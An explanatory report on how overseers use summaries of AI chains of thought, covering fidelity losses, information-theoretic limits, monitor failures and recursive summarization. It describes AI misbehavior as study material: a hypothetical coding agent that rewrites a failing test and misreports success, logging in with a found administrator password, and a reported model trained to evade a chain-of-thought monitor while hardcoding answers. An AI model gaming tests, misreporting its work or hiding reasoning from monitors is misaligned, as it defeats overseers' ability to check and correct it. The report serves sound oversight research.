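# Summaries of AI reasoning in oversight: the time they save and the errors they hide

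## Why overseers read summaries of AI reasoning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers or acts. The text it writes for itself is its chain of thought. This text can show people who check AI systems how a wrong answer or a forbidden action came about. But there is often too much of it to read, so they read a summary instead, usually written by another model.

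A model might produce 30,000 tokens of reasoning on a single task. Tokens, the units language models read and write, are short words or pieces of longer ones, so this comes to about 22,500 words, which take about 94 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A 300-word summary takes 75 seconds. In an eight-hour day without breaks, a reviewer could read five reasoning traces of this length or 384 summaries.

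This example describes no particular system, but its figures are realistic. The usual rule of thumb is three-quarters of a word per token, which is consistent with *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), in which 19 models wrote 3.6 to 4.2 characters per token on a set of 50 tasks. The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies and found that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to the Center for Educational Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, so the 94 minutes could be 75 for a fast reader and more than two hours for a slow one. These speeds are for ordinary prose, and someone checking whether each step of a proof follows from the one before will read more slowly.

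### How long the traces are

Thirty thousand tokens is long for a chain of thought. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on grading them, reports mean lengths from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. Hard problems take many more. A table in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 models, reproduced in Kellogg (2025), lists the tokens that several models used on each benchmark. GPT-5 used about 13,000 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. V3.2-Speciale, a variant that DeepSeek considered too verbose for deployment, used 77,000 on Codeforces programming problems.

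| Model and source | Tokens | Words (approx.) | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mean in *TRACE* | 503 | 380 | 1.6 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1, mean in the first experiment of *TRACE* | 2,773 | 2,080 | 9 minutes |
| GPT-5 on AIME 2025, from Kellogg | 13,000 | 9,750 | 41 minutes |
| The illustration above | 30,000 | 22,500 | 94 minutes |
| V3.2-Speciale on Codeforces, from Kellogg | 77,000 | 57,750 | 4 hours |

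The average gpt-oss-120b trace doesn't need a summary, because reading 300 words instead of 380 would save only about twenty seconds. Summaries save more time on the longer traces in the lower rows, and the savings add up because most reviewers have more than one trace to read.

For a more recent figure, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 uses 43,000 output tokens per task on its Intelligence Index, against 26,000 for GLM-5.1. At the same conversion that is well over two hours of reading. But output tokens include the answer and any commands the model sends to its tools, and the share that goes to reasoning varies enormously. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* GLM-5.2 spent 12% of its output on thinking and Mistral-Large-4 spent 63%, with almost the same score at the end. So a large output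 count doesn't establish that the chain of thought is long. (It is small comfort to the person checking, who may have to read the tool commands as well.)

The arrival of reasoning models gave overseers much more to read. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, produced 10 to 20 times as much output with extended thinking.

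### What an overseer hopes to find there

An overseer is a person or organization responsible for judging whether an AI system's work is correct and acceptable. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), good monitoring can detect when a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorized actions, or pursues a strategy that nobody approved. Overseers do some of this work while the system is running and some afterwards. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) treats investigating past incidents as part of oversight.

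The argument for reading a system's chain of thought, as well as its actions and answers, comes from how these models work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes this argument for the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models. For each token, a Transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. To carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, the model has to write it out as a token and read it in again. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

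Overseers also read the reasoning because it can contain things that training discourages in the answer. Developers typically reward a reasoning model for its final answer and put no direct pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". From the second line, a reader can tell that the agent followed instructions from a web page, while the bank record would show only a transfer.

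In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring only actions and outputs did far worse than monitoring the chain of thought, and longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. But human overseers tend not to have time to read the long traces that hold the most evidence.

The raw trace is the chain of thought exactly as the model produced it. A reasoning summary is a shorter text that someone, usually another model, makes from the raw trace. Summary fidelity is how accurately and completely the summary reports the trace. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is how well the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. If the trace is unfaithful, even a summary with perfect fidelity gives the overseer an exact account of reasoning that did not produce the answer.

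Korbak and colleagues call raw traces incomplete representations and say a model might do the incriminating part of its reasoning elsewhere. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. These problems also affect summaries, because a summary can't restore what the trace leaves out.

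### Why automated monitors don't remove the problem

When there is too much text for people to read, the obvious remedy is a monitor, an automated system that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags problems. Monitors are usually language models. METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, notes in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, governments and third-party organizations already use them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one frontier AI agent to check another's actions and reasoning text. A monitor can easily read thirty thousand tokens, since a model like GLM-5.2 can take in a million at once.

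Monitors help a great deal, but people still have to read some of the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues write that when a monitor flags an interaction, the system can block the response, replace it with a safer action, or send it for deeper review. The reviewer is often a person, who then has a long trace to read and a warning that something in it may be wrong. Someone also has to judge how well the monitor works, which means reading at least some of what it let through. And a monitor that belongs to a customer or an outside evaluator may never receive the raw trace, in which case its speed doesn't help.

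The general name for this difficulty is scalable oversight, which means giving reliable feedback on work that is too long or too hard for a person to check directly. Length and difficulty are separate obstacles. A reviewer with a free week could read a long trace about office scheduling and judge it well, but might still be unable to judge two pages of unfamiliar mathematics. Summaries mainly address length. Researchers have also tried them as a full method of oversight, most directly in an experiment on whole books in which people could judge short pieces, and summaries of pieces, without reading the book.

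### Three things that people call a summary

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program. Two-thirds of the way through its reasoning, the agent notes that one test still fails and that it can't find the cause. It then rewrites the test to make it pass.

In its closing account of its work, the agent tells the user that it has fixed the fault and that all tests pass. The statement about the tests is true but doesn't help the user.

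Above that message, the provider (the company that runs the model) may display a reasoning summary that a second model wrote from the raw trace. It may include a line such as "Looked into a failing test and updated the test suite." A careful reader might notice "updated" and ask what changed.

A reviewer at the billing company gets a weekly report on 4,000 such sessions. It includes the number in which agents edited tests, 31, and perhaps a few examples. The report is meant to help the reviewer decide where to look. AISI has built an open-source tool for similar work, called Transect. AISI says it helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose what to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript.

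From here on, this report covers provider summaries and reviewers' reports, which overseers read in place of a text they would otherwise have to read themselves. It excludes the closing account, which is part of the work under review. Training also shapes that kind of text most directly. Korbak and colleagues observe that ordinary model output is under selection pressure to look helpful and harmless. An overseer should check the closing account against the reasoning, and a reasoning summary may be the only practical way to do it. The closing account and the summary are easy to confuse because they often appear side by side on a screen, in the same typeface and the same confident tone.

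### What the overseer gives up

A summary relieves the overseer's shortage of time. In exchange, the overseer comes to depend on what the summarizer chose to keep.

Relying on a summary carries a risk that is easy to underrate, because the reader cannot tell what was left out. Someone who instead skims the trace, reading the first ten pages and the last five, misses most of it but can report that they did not read the middle. In the billing case, a summary that does not mention an edited test looks the same whether the agent left the tests alone or the summarizer left out the edit. In a report on 4,000 sessions, such omissions can occur at two stages if one program condenses each session and another decides which of the condensed sessions to mention.

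A conscientious overseer can reasonably use summaries. A reviewer who insists on raw traces gets through five in a day and learns nothing about the other 379 that a colleague has covered in outline. If problems are rare, those five will probably contain none. Summaries that keep the revealing detail even some of the time may therefore turn up more problems than reading a tiny sample in full. Whether they do depends on how often they keep that detail, which should be measured.

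People in responsible positions also delegate their reading. Judges have clerks, and ministers have civil servants who reduce a file to two pages. This works fairly well, partly because the file still exists and a minister who suspects a problem can ask for it. An overseer of an AI system can't always do that. Among the models in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, 19 returned their thinking as text, while Grok-4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6 returned it in encrypted form, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 returned none. An outside reader can't read the raw reasoning of those last six models.

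There are arguments for not showing the original reasoning to the general public. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show chains of thought to users, who could then notice and report problems. They worried that publicity would push developers to train the reasoning to look safe, which could destroy what makes it worth reading, and they declined to recommend either course. But others may want the original too, including the developer's own safety staff, a government institute testing the model before release, or a customer whose billing program now contains a test that can't fail. If most of them will usually work from summaries, which of them should still be able to read the original?

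## What a summary keeps and what it loses

Who needs access to the original trace depends partly on what the summary loses. Only some losses leave a clue that a careful reader could follow up. The fictional examples below return to the coding agent from the billing case.

### How errors drop out

Suppose an agent writes, "The refund test still fails and I can't find the cause. I'll change the expected value so that it passes. Then update the changelog." The summary reads, "Worked on the refund code and updated the changelog." Everything in the summary is true, but it leaves out the step an overseer would most want to see, the change to the test's expected value, and nothing in it suggests a gap.

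Omission may be the most common failure of current models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared long answers by language models with answers by experts, on questions about cancer research papers. GPT-5's answers had 67 omissions and no hallucinations or distortions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's had 64 omissions and two hallucinations or distortions. Most of the omissions were minor, and the models also made dozens of points that the papers supported and the experts had not mentioned. On questions of method, though, the models often failed to consider sample size or potential errors in the papers, and potential errors are what an overseer is looking for. (Answering questions about a paper is a different job from condensing a chain of thought, so the proportions may not carry over.)

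A summary can also present a tentative conclusion as certain. For example, an agent writes, "The timeout probably comes from the database, though I haven't ruled out the network," but the summary reads, "Traced the timeout to the database." An engineer who believes the summary will stop looking at the network.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. A separate model judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. Averaged over the tasks, the level of certainty changed in 30% of rewrites by gpt-5.4-nano and 49% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. When two of the models rewrote findings as news, it changed in about 75% of rewrites. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. One radiology report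 gave lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the model's paraphrase gave it as the explanation. People disagree a good deal about how certain a sentence sounds, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the judging model matched the average human view better than a typical annotator did.

The sentences in that experiment were short, and the models had little reason to cut anything. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 real summaries by ten models. They counted changes such as turning a past-tense result about the patients in one trial into a present-tense claim about patients in general. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in experts' summaries of the same articles. The models date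 from 2023 to early 2025, and their results varied. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

It isn't obvious how to prevent this. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy, the models overgeneralized more. They overgeneralized far less when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, was set to zero. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which likewise always takes the most probable next token, made certainty distortion worse. The two papers measured different things on different models, so both results could be right.

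A summarizer can also leave out a contradiction. Suppose an agent writes, "The ledger gives 412 open invoices. The database gives 388. These should agree. I'll go with 412." The summary reads, "Counted the open invoices and found 412." The reader can't tell that the agent had good reason to doubt the number. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a provider's summary may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) suggests that models did something similar when they revised their own summaries, as they tended to drop content they judged uncertain.

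Sometimes the summarizer adds a claim with no basis in the trace. An agent might write, "Edited the tax function. Done," and the summary might read, "Edited the tax function and checked it against last year's invoices." *LEMON* (2026) gives a real example from the small model Qwen2.5-3B. A news article gave the hours of an airport ramp agent's shift. The model's summary added that he had been working overtime, that he was reportedly exhausted, and that Alaska Airlines was investigating. Such an article might well contain all three claims, so a reader would have no reason to doubt them.

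A summary can also invent a claim by combining true statements. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types of error in summaries of financial texts, including merging separate statements into a false one. If the agent passed the unit tests and skipped the integration tests, a merged version might read "ran the unit and integration tests, which passed". A reader who has the trace can at least look up an invented claim there.

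A summary can report an error correctly and still be of limited use. "The agent made an arithmetic mistake while adding up the invoices" is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone correct the figure because it leaves out which step was wrong.

### Knowing that something is wrong without knowing where

Suppose the agent adds up 400 invoices and copies one of them as $5,400 instead of $4,500. The summary gives the agent's total as $1,284,900, but the company's bank statement shows $1,284,000, so the reviewer knows there is an error. A bookkeeper might also suspect that the agent swapped two digits, because a difference divisible by nine often means this. But swapping two digits in any of several dozen invoices could produce the same $900 difference and the same summary, so even an expert couldn't tell from the summary which invoice was copied wrongly. To find out, someone has to check the trace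 or the invoices.

Information theory gives a rough idea of how much harder localization is. It measures information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, use a result called Fano's inequality to find the least information that a text must carry for its reader to reach a given accuracy:

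I ≥ H − [h(1 − α) + (1 − α) log₂(κ − 1)]

Here H is the reader's initial uncertainty, α is the accuracy, κ is the number of possible answers, and h(u) = −u log₂ u − (1 − u) log₂(1 − u). For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, such as whether a trace contains an error, 70% accuracy requires at least 0.119 bits, 90% at least 0.531, and 99% at least 0.919.

The same formula applies to finding the wrong invoice. With 400 equally likely candidates, H is log₂ 400, or 8.64 bits. At 90% accuracy the bracketed term is 1.33 bits, and subtracting it leaves about 7.3 bits, nearly fourteen times what detection requires. A reader could learn from a one-word summary, such as "error", whether there is a mistake, but not which invoice contains it.

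### Why a summary can't add evidence

Call the misbehavior M, the trace T and the summary S. The mutual information I(M;T) is the average number of bits by which T reduces uncertainty about M, for a reader who makes perfect use of it. If the summarizer writes S from T alone, then

I(M;S) ≤ I(M;T)

A summary can keep or lose the trace's evidence about whether the agent misbehaved, but it can't add to it. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Given the trace, the summary depends only on the summarizer's general tendencies and chance, and neither is related to whether this agent misbehaved on this occasion.

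This limit applies to a summary written from T alone. A summarizer that is also given the code changes could report an edited test that the agent never mentioned in its reasoning, and the limit would then come from the trace and the code together. General knowledge, such as the fact that a certain command disables a test, helps a summarizer interpret what the agent wrote, but the inequality still holds because that knowledge is not new evidence about what the agent did.

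The two sides are equal only when S is sufficient for M, which means that a perfect reader who already has S would learn nothing more about M from T. Otherwise, the summary can lose a surprising amount of information. Suppose half of all agents cheat and a cheating agent always reveals it in one line of the trace. The trace then carries one bit about cheating. If the summarizer keeps that line half the time and never invents one, the summary carries only 0.31 bits, less than half as much as the trace. Three-quarters of the summaries look clean, and a third of those come from agents that cheated.

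### Sufficient for which question?

Whether a summary is sufficient depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose one agent works out that the answer to a problem is 42, and a second agent finds a file of answers and copies 42 from it. Both traces can be summarized as "The agent concluded that the answer is 42." That is enough for a reader who wants to know the conclusion, but it doesn't help one who wants to know whether the agent cheated.

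Anwar and colleagues have a more general version of this, for properties that depend on the model's output, such as whether a program contains hardcoded answers. Write O for the output and X for the prompt. The information that a trace carries about the output splits into two parts:

I(O;T|X) = I(M;T|X) + I(O;T|M,X)

The first part is what the trace reveals about the misbehavior, and the second is everything else it reveals about the output. The total can be large even when the first part is zero, so a trace can reveal a lot about what a model will produce without helping to monitor it. The same algebra applies to a summary. For example, "Wrote a short Python function that joins a list and a string" narrows down the program a great deal but doesn't show whether it works by hardcoding.

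What a summarizer keeps depends on the summary's purpose, as researchers' prompts show. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) prompts its summarizer for the "most important conclusion or core logical outcome" of each block of reasoning, including any equations and values that make up the finding. Such a summary should work well for finding out what the model concluded. But if an agent tampers with a test on the way to a conclusion, a summarizer following this prompt would be right to omit the tampering, because it isn't the conclusion.

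*RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) turns old reasoning traces into material that helps models solve new problems. One of its prompts is for a cheatsheet of at most seven steps and includes the instruction "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts." That is sensible for a cheatsheet, but it would remove evidence an overseer needs, since a failed attempt is often the reason an agent starts looking for a shortcut. Another prompt is for a list of failure patterns, why they are tempting and how to detect them, with an instruction not to reproduce the full solution. The two prompts could produce almost entirely different summaries of the same trace.

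An overseer's prompt would probably look more like the one in *GenMem* (2026), which compresses records of an agent's work for later reuse. That prompt requires a numbered list of steps, the steps that most affected the answer, the concrete evidence for them, and a "failure signal" that explains where an incorrect or unverified run probably went wrong. If the record contains only a direct answer, the summarizer must mark it as low-evidence and not describe a procedure that the record doesn't show. A model might not follow every instruction in its prompt.

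### Why summaries can still help

By the data-processing inequality, a reader with unlimited time and skill should never prefer a summary to the trace. People with only ten minutes for a 94-minute trace reasonably prefer the summary.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information for readers with limited computing power. Its example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted text carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a real person the encrypted text is nearly useless, so decrypting it increases the information they can extract, even though it adds none in Shannon's sense.

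To capture this, they define a set V of the prediction methods available to the reader. The quantity H_V(M|T) is the lowest average penalty that the reader can achieve when predicting M from T with a method in V, where the penalty is larger the less probability the reader gave to what turned out to be true. H_V(M) is the same thing with no text to read. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(T → M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M|T)

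If V contains every possible method, I_V equals Shannon's mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds. With a smaller V, processing can increase I_V, so I_V(S → M) can be greater than I_V(T → M) even though I(M;S) is never greater than I(M;T).

Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information, in violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says, less dramatically, that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. That seems the better way to think about summaries, because it reminds us that the evidence must already have been in the trace.

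For a reviewer with ten minutes, V contains only the judgments a person could reach in ten minutes, enough time to read about a tenth of that trace. A good summarizer can show them the line that reveals a problem. It can also make up for a lack of skill, for example by explaining to someone who doesn't program that the new version of a test will pass whatever the code does. Human readers do seem to have the limits assumed in the theory. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long chains of thought overloading and lost track of the reasoning when a model corrected itself, and those in *ReTrace* (2025) described a model's strategy better from a structured view than from the raw text.

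Automated monitors have limits too. Anwar and colleagues apply the concept of usable information to them and show that a monitor reading the chain of thought can outperform one reading the output, even when the output contains more information in Shannon's sense. Information that a weak monitor would struggle to work out from the code may be explicit in the reasoning. A summary could similarly help a weak monitor with a hard-to-follow trace, though Anwar and colleagues don't address that case.

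### When a summary beats partial reading

Suppose one sentence in a 400-sentence trace reveals the misbehavior, and a reader who sees that sentence recognizes the problem 90% of the time. If the reader has time for 60 sentences of the raw trace, the reading share f is 60/400, or 0.15, and the chance of catching the problem is 0.15 × 0.9, or 13.5%.

The alternative is a summary of 20 sentences. Its retention rate q is the probability that it keeps the telling sentence. A summarizer that picks sentences indiscriminately has a q of 20/400, or 0.05. An alert summarizer, one that looks for trouble, might have a q of 0.8. (That figure is an assumption for the sake of the example. Measured results for monitors that read shortened reasoning come later.)

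| What the reader reads | Chance that it includes the telling sentence | Chance of catching the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 60 sentences of the raw trace | 0.15 | 13.5% |
| An indiscriminate 20-sentence summary | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| An alert 20-sentence summary | 0.80 | 72% |
| All 400 sentences | 1.00 | 90% |

If the reader is equally good at recognizing the sentence in either text, the summary is better only when q, the chance that it keeps the sentence, exceeds f, the fraction of the trace the reader has time to read. Someone who could read most of a trace should therefore rely on a summary only if the summarizer is very good, while someone who could read only 2% of it risks little by doing so.

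The indiscriminate summary is slightly better than it looks, because it takes a third of the time. Twenty sentences of the raw trace would also catch 4.5%. A reviewer with a long queue could read three such summaries in place of one 60-sentence sample and expect to catch the same number of problems. The rule that q must exceed f applies to a reviewer with one trace to judge. For a queue, the fair comparison is catches per minute, and the alert summarizer yields sixteen times as many as either the indiscriminate summary or the raw sample.

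These numbers depend on several assumptions, and real traces will break some of them:

- The telling sentence is equally likely to be anywhere. If agents usually cheat near the end, a reader who picks the last 60 sentences will do much better than 13.5%.
- One sentence is enough. Suppose instead that the agent notes a $500 spending limit early on and pays out $5,000 much later, and that neither line is suspicious without the other. Sixty sentences picked at random would include both only about 2% of the time. A summarizer that kept each line with probability 0.8, independently, would keep both 64% of the time.
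- The reader recognizes the problem equally well in both texts. This is doubtful, because summarizers rephrase. "Changed the expected value so that it passes" is alarming, and "updated the test suite" is not. With unequal recognition, the summary wins when q times the recognition rate for the summary exceeds f times the rate for the trace. At a q of 0.8, the summary stays ahead of the 60-sentence sample as long as readers recognize the rephrased evidence more than about 17% of the time.
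- False alarms cost nothing. In practice an invented claim could send a reviewer after a problem that never existed.
- The agent isn't trying to fool the summarizer. An agent that phrased its reasoning so as to look dull could push q down, perhaps a long way.

The invoice problem also remains, because a reader who catches the misbehavior from a summary may still not know which of the 400 sentences to read.

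### A perfect summary of a misleading trace

In every case so far, the trace contained the evidence. An unfaithful trace may leave it out, and a more accurate summary of that trace would not restore it.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python functions, showing it two tests for each function and withholding a third. In one run, the whole chain of thought was a single sentence about having only two cases to handle, "so we can hardcode the results." A monitor easily detected this. In other runs, the training also rewarded the model for passing the monitor's check. One of the resulting traces describes a proper general method of going through the elements and leaving out any nested ones. But the program just returns the expected results for the two visible tests, and the monitor didn't flag it. An accurate summary of that trace might read "planned to go through the elements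 and leave out nested ones."

A trace can also sound honest and have little to do with the answer. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, inserted flawed steps into the reasoning of Qwen 3-4B while it judged whether requests for music playlists were safe. In hard cases, the flawed steps produced lasting changes in the model's internal activity. In easy cases, their effect soon faded, which suggests that the written reasoning had little influence on the answer there. The study tested only one small model on synthetic requests.

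Monitorability, unlike fidelity, depends on who is reading the summary and what they are looking for. "Edited a failing test to make it pass" would be a low-fidelity summary of a 30,000-token trace because it leaves out almost everything. It would still be ideal for a monitor whose only job is to catch test tampering, but useless to one looking for unauthorized payments.

A monitor can also fail when it has all the evidence. Li, Ma and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, that model's reasoning trace, and the reference answer. The jury had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one model's analyses, it matched the human label 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Three models produced 34 incorrect analyses in total, and the jury labeled four of them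 incorrect. Two people with the same materials agreed moderately well, so the task was not impossible. Anwar and colleagues would call this elicitation error (a failure to judge the property) rather than an information gap (a failure to interpret the trace). Newer models may well do better, but a more complete summary would not have helped this jury, which already had the full trace.

In their other experiment, Li, Ma and colleagues told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong answer, then asked a monitor whether the endorsement had changed the model's answer. The monitor was right in all 22 cases. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer was also right in all 22, so the monitor's perfect score is no evidence that the trace was faithful, or even that the monitor needed to read it.

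## Recursive summarization: judging a whole from summaries of its parts

In the examples so far, a summarizer read a whole trace and condensed it once. If a text is too long for that, the summarizer can use recursive summarization, which means summarizing each part of the text and then summarizing those summaries until a single one covers everything. Researchers at OpenAI tried this on whole novels in 2021, partly to find out whether people could supervise a model's work on a book they had not read.

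### Where the method came from

The experiment grew out of two proposals from 2018 for training models on tasks that people can't judge unaided. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person who can't answer a hard question breaks it into easier subquestions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

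One intended use was answering questions about long documents, such as what the largest risks would be in carrying out a hundred-page design document. The person looks only at small parts of the document and passes on questions about smaller and smaller pieces, until each question depends on an isolated fact. This assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone.

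Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find its position after 40 shuffles, the algorithm first gets its position after 20, and then the position that an item starting there reaches after another 20. The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, because a correct answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below. They point out that the experiments don't show whether people can break up real-world tasks in this way.

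The other proposal, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), was recursive reward modeling, in which models help a person evaluate another model's work. Its example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants help the person judge the novel by summarizing the plot and character development, checking the grammar, and so on. The list of things to check has to be exhaustive, because the agent may change any neglected aspect of the novel in undesirable ways. The paper left open whether small mistakes by the assistants would lead to larger mistakes in the agents trained with their help.

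### How OpenAI summarized whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a version of this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, using books, mostly fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Their GPT-3-family models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words.

In iterated amplification, a person chooses the subquestions, but Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule. A text that is short enough is summarized directly, and a longer one is cut into chunks of similar length, which are summarized separately. An average book produced about 200 chunks of around 600 tokens. Summarizing one of these chunks is a leaf task, and condensing a run of neighboring summaries into one is a composition task. Each composition task in the first layer combined ten to thirteen leaf summaries, which left about 20 summaries for the whole book. Higher layers combined up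 to eight at a time until only one remained.

The text usually went through four rounds of summarizing. Each task was meant to shrink its input by a factor of five to ten, though often by less near the top of the tree. No summary could be longer than 384 tokens. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also received as many of its own earlier summaries from the same level of the tree as would fit.

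Training used people whom the paper calls labelers, and it had three parts:

1. Labelers wrote summaries for individual tasks, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Labelers compared two of the model's summaries for the same task and chose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices.
3. The summarizer practiced by reinforcement learning. It wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

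Each score applied to a single task in the tree. The model was not rewarded when a leaf summary proved useful higher up, or penalized for leaving out a fact needed in a later summary. So the reinforcement learning did not directly teach the model to keep small details that might matter later.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, and human summaries sometimes got these scores too. But on average the models did much worse than people. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The models also mixed up characters, and their summaries often read like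 lists of events.

Recursive summarization saved a lot of labor. A labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The time spent on 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books.

### What the labelers compared

During training, labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that task. For a leaf task, that text was a passage from the book. For a composition task, it was a set of other summaries, so the labeler could check only whether the new summary was true to them.

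In the billing case, suppose one chunk of the trace contains the line "I'll change the expected value so that it passes", and the leaf summary of that chunk is "Worked on the refund test." The next summary up reads "Worked on refunds and updated the changelog." This is a good summary of its input. Labelers could give every composition task in the tree full marks, and the final summary would still leave out the edited test. Similarly, if a leaf summary falsely adds that the agent checked its figures against last year's invoices, every later labeler will find the claim in the input and mark it as accurate.

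In an appendix, Wu and colleagues write that labelers would ideally have judged each summary against the whole stretch of the book it covered. Labelers would have used the lower-level summaries as an aid and could have gone back to the original when those summaries were confusing or contradicted one another. Wu and colleagues thought this might have helped with the accumulation of errors. They chose the simpler design because their models could take in so little text, and because the alternative would have complicated their software and made the labelers' work somewhat harder.

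Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries from any of the individual tasks. Wu and colleagues found this unsurprising, since errors from every level end up in the final summary. Some of the gap may also come from the judges, because those who rated whole-book summaries had read the book and could see what was missing, while someone rating a composition task could not. Under either explanation, an overseer who knew only the scores for the parts would have overestimated the quality of the whole-book summary.

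Poor summaries low in the tree also made the higher ones harder to judge. Labelers agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This may partly explain why training on the full tree produced no better book summaries than training on just the first composition task and its leaves.

### Three failures, in novels and in traces

Wu and colleagues describe three ways that splitting a book into parts can mislead the summarizer. All three have close equivalents in an AI agent's reasoning.

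The first comes from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. An agent might similarly note early in its trace that the database named "sandbox" is in fact the live one. Fifteen thousand tokens later it writes, "Clearing the sandbox before the next run." A summarizer that sees only the second chunk will report some routine tidying. The earlier summaries that come with the chunk will help only if one of them kept the remark about the name. (The mistake can also go the other way. If the agent had called a scratch copy "production", the summary might report a disaster that never happened.)

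Some details become important only later. Suppose an agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and notes that it doesn't need the password. A summary of that chunk would reasonably leave this out. Much later, the agent can't get the access it wants, so it logs in as the administrator and completes the task. Wu and colleagues' method passed summaries forward to later chunks but never revised an early summary in light of what came after. The final summary may therefore include the login but not where the password came from.

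Recursive summarization can also lose a theme made up of details that are each too small to keep. In a novel, resentment between two characters might build over many chapters through slights too minor for any chapter summary. In a trace, an agent might skip forty checks, each time with a remark like "probably fine". Each skipped check is trivial on its own, but together they mean that the agent verified very little. If each leaf summary has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning its skipped check, about four will mention it, and the next level may well drop those four as minor. A simple program that counted the phrase "probably fine" would detect this pattern better than the tree of summaries.

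Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn where to divide a text instead of following a fixed rule. They expect this to help with some of these problems but perhaps not with the scattered theme.

### How losses compound

In a tree, the telling detail has to survive every level. If the retention rate q is 0.8 at each level and the losses are independent, the chance that the detail survives all four levels of a typical book tree is

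0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

With four levels of summaries, the chance of catching the problem falls from the earlier alert summary's 72% to 37%, which is still far better than the 13.5% from reading part of the raw trace. Each level would have to keep the detail about 95% of the time to bring the overall retention rate back to 80%. When a reader needs two details together, such as a spending limit and a payment that exceeds it, both survive four levels only 17% of the time.

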